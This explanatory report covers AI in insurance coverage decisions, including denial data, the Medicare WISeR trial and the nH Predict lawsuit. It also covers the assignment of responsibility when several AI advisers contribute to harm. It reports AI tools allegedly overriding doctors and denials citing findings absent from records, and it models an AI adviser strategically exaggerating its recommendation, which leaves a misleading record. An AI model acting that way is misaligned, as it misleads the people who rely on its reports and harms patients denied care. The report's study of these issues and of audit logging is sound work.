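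| Type of care | Denied | Appealed | Approved on appeal | Denied and not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65 | 23 | 8 | 57 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54 | 17 | 7 | 47 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Patients appealed only 18% of skilled nursing denials, but nearly all of those appeals succeeded. The other denials were not necessarily wrong, because people may appeal their strongest cases. An insurer may also give in on appeal to avoid the independent review, since losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. Even so, insurers were probably wrong about more than a few of the patients who didn't appeal. A first denial also delayed care by five to six days on average.

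Across all services, denials are less common. Insurers had to publish their 2025 figures by the end of March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) combines the figures from the largest insurers. The table includes Medicaid, which is public insurance for people with low incomes, and the Marketplace, which sells individual policies under the Affordable Care Act.

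| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The median decision took about a day, and KFF attributes that speed at least partly to technology, including AI. But the rules do not require insurers to publish the number of requests, the reasons for denials or the results for each service, so the figures cannot show whether AI makes denials more or less common. The figures may not be comparable either. According to KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved or Denied*, UnitedHealthcare's website reported that it approved 95% of Medicare Advantage requests, while the August analysis found that its parent company denied 17% of standard ones. The two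 figures presumably count different things.

### The fight over diagnosis codes

If the man goes to rehabilitation, software may also help choose the diagnosis codes on the bill. Insurers generally pay more for patients with more serious conditions. Billing for a more serious condition than the patient's records support is called upcoding.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, blames AI-assisted coding for about $942 million in added costs over two years. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports the association's reasoning that spending rose without the increase in treatment one would expect if patients were sicker. In March the association had published a larger estimate of $2.3 billion, in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*. That figure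 covers roughly the three years to early 2025, so the two periods probably overlap, and adding the figures together could count some costs twice.

One of the association's examples is anaemia after blood loss in childbirth. According to *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a rise in this diagnosis added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year at the hospitals studied.

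The American Hospital Association (AHA), whose members receive the payments, calls claims of this kind "unsubstantiated" in its August *Fact Sheet* (2026) and argues that they ignore other causes of the growth in coding. The fact sheet predates the $942 million estimate, so it does not answer that study directly. In LaPointe's article, companies that sell the billing tools similarly said that AI corrects years of incomplete records. HFMA (2026), a publisher for hospital finance staff, cites a provider expert who read the March study the same way.

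Everyone in this argument has money at stake, and the insurers' main evidence could reflect either unsupported diagnoses or more complete records. For example, a new mother may have mild anaemia that needs no treatment. A busy doctor might once have left it out of her record. If software includes it, the record becomes more accurate and the bill larger, but her care stays the same. Independent coders could compare a sample of bills with the full medical records, without knowing which hospitals used AI. If they found the anaemia in the records, the complaint would be about payment rules that reward hospitals for listing it, and switching off the software would not fix those rules.

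### Medicare's trial of AI review

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, almost never required prior authorization until January 2026. It then began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must request approval for 13 services that the Medicare agency, CMS, considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

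CMS had reason to worry about waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). How CMS pays the reviewers is harder to defend. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026), the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, whereas Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews.

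The payment design has two safeguards. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and it earns less if it scores badly on quality. But patients rarely appeal. If they appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients who were denied skilled nursing, appeals would reverse only 17 of every 100 denials, and the company could still earn money from up to 83. Low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the payment design and sued CMS for records.

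Doctors told KFF Health News about denials that looked like AI errors. One Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. The companies say that humans make the final decisions, and the head of Humata Health, which handles requests from Oklahoma, had not heard of any AI hallucinations. These are only a few cases from frustrated doctors, and a tired human could make the same mistakes. But if a clinician reviewed Webb's request, as the rules require, that clinician missed or didn't look for the four statements in the record.

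The evidence of delays is much stronger, because some of it comes from CMS itself. CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

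Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, told KFF Health News that the goal was to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care" and that payment backlogs were being resolved. The New Jersey company took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The start was rushed for the Ohio company too, which warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked.

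The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes the first independent study of the trial's effects. The researchers used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Over six months, spinal injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include but later removed, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the decline. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients lost was wasteful or necessary.

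The drop in injections also shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Either the companies had fixed their systems or doctors had learned what to write. In both cases, much of the early drop would have come from paperwork, since the number of patients who needed an injection was presumably the same in winter and spring.

The companies may no longer be advisers in any useful sense. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. CMS still supervises them, and it threatened to withhold the Ohio company's pay. But a patient who wants an explanation has to get it from a company with a financial interest in the answer. The head of one Washington hospital group complained, in Cantwell's *WISeR snapshot report*, that denials arrived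 "with no explanation".

Congress has so far left the trial running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled. Current government funding expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could revisit the issue in the next spending bill.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The real dispute closest to the case of the man recovering from a stroke is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, overriding the patients' doctors.

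UnitedHealth argues that the algorithm only advises. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum called the tool "a guide" to the care a patient may need and said staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. If so, a person made each decision and should be able to give reasons that don't mention the algorithm.

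The news outlet STAT reported contrary evidence, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge: lawsuit over UnitedHealth use of AI can continue* recounts. Internal documents allegedly showed that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, clinicians had practically no room to disagree with the algorithm, so their signatures are evidence only that they met the goal.

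The court has not yet decided which account is true. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, because some records went back almost nine years. In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence on whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members.

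By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The families say that members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct, and want damages for the difference. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company knew about this claim for months and raised the new defence too late. Nearly three years after the families sued, much of the argument is about procedure and money, and the court has not yet ruled on what role the algorithm played in the denials.

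### Why a vote or an average would fail

Averaging works for hurricane forecasts because every model predicts the same storm. Suppose the hospital's system recommends 20 days of rehabilitation for the man and the insurer's recommends 10. An arbitrator who always takes the average would approve 15. Once the hospital knows this, it can ask for 30 days and get 20. The insurer can then offer none and bring the average back to 15, but by then neither number is an estimate of how much therapy he needs.

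Voting has a similar weakness. Two advisers with opposite answers produce a tie, and a third adviser would break it in favor of whichever side chose that adviser.

Even if both systems gave honest estimates, they could still disagree about what to do. Suppose both give the man a 30% chance of living at home again if he gets intensive therapy. The hospital recommends therapy whenever the chance is above 20%, and the insurer approves it only above 50%. Averaging the two estimates would not help, because they are already the same. The hospital and the insurer disagree about how high the chance must be to justify a stay that costs Medicare about $24,000 on average, and more data about the patient cannot settle that.

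### Advice that anticipates another AI

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out mathematically how an adviser should change its recommendation if the decision-maker may also consult a second AI. In their model, the adviser can predict the second AI's answer but doesn't know whether the decision-maker will ask for it. The decision-maker takes all the advice at face value and uses a weighted average of it.

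Let m be the decision-maker's own estimate, with a weight of 1. The adviser's recommendation is S, with weight a, and the second AI's is P, with weight b. The final decision is then

- without the second AI: (m + aS) / (1 + a)
- with the second AI: (m + aS + bP) / (1 + a + b)

The adviser wants the decision to be as close as possible to a target T, and large misses count disproportionately because the model squares them. If the chance of consultation is p, the best recommendation is

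S = T + (T − m)/a + Δ(T − P)

The second term corrects for the decision-maker's own view, and the third pushes against the second AI. The strength of the push is

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p), where t = b/(1 + a)

Suppose an independent doctor is deciding how many days of rehabilitation the man should have. She would choose 20 without any advice, and the hospital also wants 20. The second AI would recommend 10. She gives the hospital's recommendation the same weight as her own view and the second AI's twice as much, so a = 1, b = 2 and t = 1.

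If the hospital recommends 20 days, she approves all 20 unless she consults the second AI, in which case she approves 15. If there is a 50% chance that she consults it, Δ is 0.4 and the hospital does best by recommending 24 days.

| Chance that she consults the second AI | Hospital's best recommendation | Decision without the second AI | Decision with the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 days | 20 days | n/a |
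| 50% | 24 days | 22 days | 16 days |
| 80% | 30 days | 25 days | 17.5 days |
| 100% | 40 days | n/a | 20 days |

The hospital gets exactly what it wants only when it knows for certain whether she will consult the second AI. Otherwise it has to compromise, and she approves either more or fewer days than it wants, depending on whether she consults that AI.

A hospital may exaggerate its recommendation without being greedy. If 20 days is best for the patient, a hospital that cares only about him would still do better, on average, to recommend 24. But the exaggeration makes the record misleading, because someone who later reads "24 days" would naturally take it for the hospital's medical opinion, which was 20. A reviewer therefore needs the system's original estimate as well as the recommendation it sent.

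Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city, such as the number of applications for a grant. When participants saw advice from two AIs, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess and divided the rest between the AIs, roughly as the model assumes. Shifting one AI's advice to offset the other's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand, and the experiment did not involve hospitals or insurers, so it provides no evidence that either side's software shifts its advice in this way.

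The model also assumes that only one adviser acts strategically, whereas both sides could in a coverage dispute. A real insurer's reviewer, unlike the model's trusting doctor, would soon learn that hospitals exaggerate and would start to discount their requests, which would hurt any hospital that reported honestly. A more encouraging extension of the model penalizes the adviser for departing from an honest recommendation, which moves its best recommendation back toward the honest one. A regulator could impose such a penalty by auditing recommendations and issuing fines for those that the patient's record does not support.

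### A human reviewer

Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to a KFF count that Digital Health Insights cites. Many of these laws require a person to make or review denials. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

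These laws establish who must answer for a denial, but they can't ensure that the reviewer has the time or freedom to disagree with the software. WISeR also requires human review, yet one denial cited numbness that the patient didn't have. The reviewer also works for one of the parties. A regulator could learn more by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule a recommended denial. If they almost never do, an outside check of a sample of cases would show whether the software is very accurate or the review is a formality.

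Many patients fall outside these laws because federal law exempts employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer itself pays for care. Most workers with employer coverage have such a plan. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* puts the number of people state law doesn't cover at 156 million, though this seems to be everyone with employer coverage. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override many state AI laws. It has issued executive orders against them, but National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an order alone can't override a state law.

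### Disclosure

Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors, the public and the state regulator. But this disclosure alone gives the man recovering from a stroke almost nothing he can act on. He also needs to know which coverage rule his request failed to meet and what evidence the insurer relied on. With that information, Webb could point to the four places where the record contradicted the denial.

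Regulators can use more technical information. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated review system at any time, and California requires insurers to assess their tools' accuracy periodically. An inspector could look for patterns that no single patient could detect, such as a system recommending denial far more often for expensive care. Hospitals' coding software should get the same scrutiny, because the laws on coverage decisions apply mostly to insurers.

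### Independent appeal

Independent review addresses the conflict of interest because neither side employs the reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes to an independent reviewer automatically if the insurer upholds its own denial. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no automatic outside medical review, and insurers there reverse fewer denials on appeal. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more careful at the first appeal. The comparison is only suggestive because the markets cover different patients and services.

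The patient still has to make the first appeal, and most patients never do. Pennsylvania lets patients request an outside review through an online form, and AI tools that draft appeal letters may also help. Making appeals easier would also lead to more appeals and more work for reviewers. Medicare has already had to allow for the cost of extra appeals under WISeR.

A regulator could also have independent reviewers check a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. This would show how often insurers wrongly refuse patients who don't appeal, which the published figures can't show. In WISeR, CMS could then cut a company's pay according to its error rate in the sample, so a wrong denial would cost the company money even if the patient didn't appeal.

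### Shared criteria

Many disputes would be simpler if the hospital's and insurer's systems applied the same published criteria to the same medical record. The systems might still disagree about whether the patient met a particular criterion, but a third party could check that. In the example, the criteria would also have to specify whether a 30% chance of going home is enough. Whoever wrote them would answer for that choice, and the patient could find out about it before he was ill.

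However, criteria are not always public, and a patient can hardly challenge a decision if he can't read the rules behind it. An early planning document for WISeR, which EFF obtained, discussed adding drugs that had no publicly available coverage criteria.

The hospital's software can also use published criteria to work out what a successful request looks like. If the rules require "severe weakness", notes may start to describe more patients as severely weak. The insurer's software would be checking the hospital's wording, and neither system would have examined the patient. Criteria based on measurements, such as how far the patient can walk in six minutes, are harder to exaggerate, and an independent clinician can repeat the test.

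## Finding which adviser caused a bad decision

An appeal can overturn a bad decision without showing which adviser caused it, but anyone who wants to repair the system or hold a vendor to account has to find that out. The obvious test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the harm would still have happened if one adviser had answered differently. It works when the decision depended on one adviser, but it can fail when several advisers agreed.

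Suppose five AI advisers vote on whether to operate, the hospital follows the majority, and the operation kills the patient. If all five voted to operate, changing any one vote would still leave a majority of four to one. If an adviser counts as a cause only when changing its vote would have changed the decision, none of the five caused it, even though their votes together decided the matter.

### Degrees of responsibility

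In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a measure that avoids this result. It counts how many other votes would have to change to make one adviser's vote decisive. If that number is k, the adviser's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k).

After a 5 to 0 vote, two advisers would have to switch before any one of the other three could reverse the decision by switching too, so k is 2 and each adviser's degree is 1/3. If the vote was 3 to 2, any one adviser in the majority could have reversed the decision by switching, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each of those three. The two who voted against operating have a degree of 0.

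| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Degree for each adviser in the majority | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

As the last column shows, the degrees don't add up to 1. A degree of 1/3 therefore does not mean a third of the blame, and a court could not use the degrees as percentages to divide compensation among five vendors.

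The degrees also depend on the voting rule. If the hospital operated only when all five advisers approved, the same advice would lead to the same outcome, but each adviser would have a degree of 1 because any of them could have prevented the operation. The calculation does not include whoever chose the rule.

The measure also doesn't specify what counts as a separate vote. Suppose three of the five products run the same model. An investigator could reasonably treat their votes as a single block of three, because a single fault would change them all. The shared model then has a degree of 1, and the other two advisers have 0 because they could never outvote it. If the investigator counted each product separately, all five would have a degree of 1/3.

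The degree of responsibility also doesn't measure fault. An adviser that misread a clear scan gets the same degree as one that made a reasonable judgment about a blurred scan. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, that takes account of what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. To apply this measure to an AI adviser, an investigator would still have to decide what the vendor ought to have known.

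### Can AI find the mistake?

Votes are easy to recount, but many AI systems work in sequence, with each agent building on earlier agents' output, so an early mistake may cause a failure much later. Failure attribution means finding which component caused such a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models can do this.

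The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts divided up the logs and, for each failure, named one agent and one step as the cause. Each expert marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total.

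The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. A panel that voted 5 to 0 for a harmful operation would therefore contain no decisive error, because correcting any one vote would still leave a 4 to 1 majority for operating.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o. It identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once. It identified the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it went through the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. Random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

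The methods did better at finding patterns across failures. Over all the failures of one hand-built system, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A hospital could use such a tool to decide which adviser to repair first, even if the tool is too unreliable to explain one patient's death.

### Results up to late 2026

Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When's shorter logs (9 steps on average) and its longer ones (29 steps on average). *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model for failure attribution and also gave that model's predictions as hints to a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

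| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each task (2025) | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | All | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | All | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Best of the newer models | Shorter | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Best of the newer models | Longer | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

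The percentages for the newer models match test sets of 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones, so one log changes a longer-log score by 3.6 points, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance.

Specialised training helps, but it doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar data. On failures similar to its training data, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, with no further training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. A hospital's advisers would probably also differ from the training data, so the hospital should test such a tool on its own past failures.

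Other researchers try to locate the faulty step using a language model's internal activity as it processes a log. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best step accuracy among the methods they compared on four benchmarks. On Who&When, their method beat the strongest alternative by 5.65 percentage points on shorter logs and 9.19 on longer ones. Zheng and colleagues found that a small Qwen model named the right step in at most 7% of the longer logs when prompted, but a simple classifier using the model's internal activity found it in 29%. They conclude that models' internal activity contains information about failures that is missing from their answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, which may account for some of the gain.

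The best score for naming the responsible agent is 82%, which leaves the wrong agent blamed in almost a fifth of cases. A suggestion this reliable is useful to an engineer who can check it in a few minutes, but it is poor evidence against a vendor.

### The agent that erred or the agent that should have checked

Finding the cause is difficult partly because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but often leave out the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that these gaps make at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. If so, some of the experts' labels are doubtful as well, and the models' scores may be too low or too high.

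Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. Using those records, an AI investigator identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With outputs alone, its accuracy was 54% for agents and 17% for steps. When it could also rerun the system from a suspicious step to check whether a correction changed the result, step accuracy rose to 33%.

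The two benchmarks also assign blame differently, so two investigators who agree on everything that happened could still blame different agents. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally blame the agent that invented the fact, because its mistake came first.

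This choice matters for advisers because the last checker is usually a person. If a hospital's policy requires the surgeon to verify all AI output, she would be to blame under Chen and colleagues' rule for any adviser's mistake that she could have caught. The rule makes sense for software whose designers gave the checker the means to check, but it would put a surgeon who can't see the evidence in Elish's moral crumple zone.

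Burgess (2026) defends a broader version of the idea, the Downstream Principle, in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. Burgess argues that whoever accepts a recommendation is responsible for acting on it, because they could have refused. An AI agent that follows a bad suggestion from a language model is responsible for following it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Under this principle, the hospital is responsible even after a 5 to 0 vote, since it could have rejected the panel's advice.

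But someone who is free to refuse advice may not be able to tell that it is wrong. The principle would also give vendors less reason to improve their products, since their customers would answer for most mistakes. Burgess does leave providers responsible for serious bugs, and accepts that complicated cases will more often end in a compromise than with a single culprit.

### Cause, authority and diffuse causation

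*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's government by the research organisation Gradient Institute, separates two questions that investigators can easily confuse: which agent caused an outcome ("causal attribution") and who authorised the agent to act ("principal attribution").

An investigator may find out which adviser caused a bad decision but not who was responsible for its advice. Suppose the log shows that a risk model recommended the fatal operation because someone had raised the level of risk it would accept. If the surgery and cardiology departments share one account, the log can't show which of them asked for the change. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and linking it to a named owner.

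Causal attribution can fail in three ways:

- **Missing records.** Nobody kept the drug checker's warning, or each vendor kept only part of the exchange.
- **Records that are hard to classify.** The log is complete, but investigators can't tell which step was decisive.
- **Diffuse causation.** No decisive step exists, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable.

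As an example of diffuse causation, suppose three advisers each recommend a different drug, and each drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points as a side effect. The patient can tolerate a fall of 25 points, so any two of the drugs would have been safe, but all three together make her collapse. Every adviser is a cause under the but-for test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, even though none of them made a mistake. With a fourth such drug, removing any one would still leave a fall of 30 points, so no adviser would be a cause under the but-for test.

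Reid and colleagues argue that better record-keeping can solve the first two problems, but that in a diffuse case only the whole group of agents can be the cause. They seem too optimistic about records that are hard to classify. Chen and colleagues gave their AI investigator complete records, and it still missed the decisive step about 70% of the time. The study's human experts also disagreed about a fair number of cases before discussing them.

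A more promising suggestion in the Australian report is to make particular roles accountable in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a decisive actor. This resembles Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands. In the blood pressure example, the hospital could make one pharmacist responsible for the combined effect of all the recommended drugs. If nobody had that job, the hospital's managers would have to explain why.

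### One firm, several firms or no common rules

How much an investigator can find out also depends on who controls the advisers. Reid and colleagues describe three tiers of governance, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. The table applies these tiers to medical advisers.

| Tier | Example | What an investigator can get | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
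| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A hospital builds and runs its own scan reader, risk model and drug checker | Every log, with one set of identities | Anything the hospital failed to record |
| Federated: several organisations follow agreed rules | Three vendors' products share patient data under a common agreement | Each vendor's records, if the agreement makes them compatible | Proof that each vendor's records are true |
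| Open: no common authority | A patient's own AI agent gathers opinions from unknown agents online | What the hospital received, and when | Who ran the other agents |

When all the advisers come from one firm, that firm can't blame anyone else for a gap in the records, because it chose what to log. It can also rerun the whole system with one adviser changed.

A hospital that buys from several vendors has at best a federated system if each vendor controls its own updates and logs, even though the hospital may think of the products as one system. Even if every vendor keeps records, the hospital may be unable to combine them, for example because one vendor identifies the case by patient and another by request number. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities, a common log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each firm on its own records. A signature stops a vendor from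 later producing a different version of a record, though it can't prove that the record is true. The hospital has to negotiate all this before an accident, because afterwards each vendor has a reason to keep its records to itself.

Without common rules, an investigator may not know how many advisers there were. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. Five agents that recommend the same treatment could all belong to one person with something to sell. The hospital can still log the advice it received, treat it as unverified and not count it as a vote. The surgeon who relies on such advice can't expect anyone else to answer for it.

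The tiers come from a review of research and conversations with companies, and Reid and colleagues did not measure how much their recommended controls help. The framework is still useful for finding the weakest connection in a system. For example, a system with three carefully governed advisers is not fully traceable if one of them takes information from an unidentified agent on the internet.

### The claim that full accountability is impossible

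Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some groups of people and AI agents can never have full accountability, however good their records are. They treat responsibility as something to divide into shares, and set four conditions for dividing it properly:

- **Attributability.** Only participants whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability.** A participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome, given what they knew and did.
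- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents respond to one another in a feedback loop. It also assumes that the loop settles into one stable result, that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it, and that each AI's behaviour is a mixture of human policy and its own.

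The paper measures an AI's "compound autonomy" by multiplying two numbers. One is how often the AI acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of the basis for its beliefs the supervisor can't infer. An AI that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. If that is the lowest value among the AIs in a loop of three participants, the proof runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so nobody else can have a share.
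2. No participant can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72, or 28%.
3. No share can therefore exceed 28%, and three shares total at most 84%.
4. The shares must add up to 100%, so 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

In general, if the smallest such loop has n participants and the lowest compound autonomy in it is Λ, the shares total at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 100% whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two participants and about 0.67 for three. The contradiction does not depend on the condition that someone must have more than a trivial share.

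According to the paper, the theorem does not cover a surgeon who reads several AI reports and then decides, if nothing she does feeds back to the AIs during that decision. Most of the advisers in this report also get no feedback during the decision. The paper's medical example does contain a feedback loop, but its compound autonomy is 0.175, below the threshold of 0.67.

A critic would most likely reject the foreseeability condition, because foresight matters to blame but doesn't cap a person's share of it. Suppose a surgeon working without any AI performs an operation she knows is unnecessary. It carries a 1% risk of death, and the patient dies. The surgeon could foresee the death with a probability of only 1%, so under the condition her share of responsibility cannot exceed 1%, and the other 99% belongs to nobody. Most people would hold her fully responsible, because she had no good reason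 to take even a small risk.

This example also shows that the conditions can conflict without AI or a feedback loop. They would also conflict if the surgeon worked with an AI of very low autonomy and neither had more than a 1% chance of foreseeing the death. Yet the paper claims that a proper division always exists below its threshold, because it assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%. That assumption is false for most accidents.

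Step 2 also has a gap, because people who can't predict an AI can still give a bad outcome a probability above zero. If similar loops have ended badly 60% of the time, every participant can foresee a bad outcome with a probability of 60%, even if no one can predict the AI's next action. Three participants could then have shares of up to 60% each, which is more than enough. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this frequency, but the main proof leaves it out, so the threshold does not follow. The paper's tests on 3,000 simulated groups don't close this gap, because they only check that the results match the formula.

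One could also reject completeness, because accountability is partly a duty to explain, and several people can each owe a full explanation of the same decision. For example, a surgeon's duty to explain why she operated does not reduce the vendor's duty to explain its scan reader.

The paper is right that feedback makes causes harder to separate. If an AI softens its warning after the surgeon objects, and she then cites the softer warning as support, the final record will show two opinions that agree. An investigator would need the earlier messages to see that her objection led the AI to soften its warning.

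### The minimum log

To find what caused a decision, an investigator must be able to replay it with one thing changed. For every step, Chen and colleagues' benchmark records which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and any tools it used. It also records the system's design and settings. A hospital with several advisers also needs the records that a medical panel should keep, such as every draft, the model behind each role, the final votes and what the doctor saw. The table lists the other records an investigator needs, especially if the advisers come from different firms.

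| What to record | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|
| The order and time of every message | Whether one adviser, or the surgeon, influenced another |
| An identity for each running copy of an adviser | Which copy gave the advice |
| The adviser's owner and the person who made the request | Who authorised the advice |
| Everything the adviser received, including the patient's data as it stood then | Whether the adviser made a mistake or received one |
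| The adviser's searches and tool results | What evidence its recommendation rested on |
| The voting formula, precedence rule or judge model's instructions | Whether a different method would have changed the decision |
| What the surgeon chose and her reason at the time | Why she rejected any warning she saw |
| Each firm's signature on its own records | Whether anyone changed them afterwards |

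If the advisers answered separately and voted, an investigator can replay the decision exactly from the saved votes and the formula that combined them. The investigator changes one vote at a time, then pairs of votes, and notes which changes alter the decision. The results also provide the numbers needed to calculate Chockler and Halpern's measure.

If the advisers read one another's answers, the investigator has to correct the suspected mistake and rerun everything that came after it. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun is weak evidence. If the system recommends surgery in 18 of 20 reruns with the original scan report, but in only 5 of 20 with a corrected one, the mistake in the report probably made a large difference. This test is possible only if the vendor has kept the old version of its model, so the hospital should require that in the contract.

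A hospital that can't afford all of this should start by saving the inputs each adviser received. In Chen and colleagues' tests, leaving out the inputs cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%, while being able to rerun the system added only 3 points. Complete inputs contain sensitive medical data, so the hospital should limit who can read them. Whether it must show them to an injured patient depends on the law.

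Investigators cannot rerun the surgeon's decision, and once she knows that the patient died, she may misremember how serious the warning looked. A one-sentence reason written before the operation is therefore more useful than a long account written afterwards.

The hospital should also test the log before it has to investigate a bad decision. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished cases, then measuring how long they take and what they miss. If a reviewer who wasn't involved can't work out which adviser recommended stopping a drug, the hospital can fix the log while the people who remember the case still work there.

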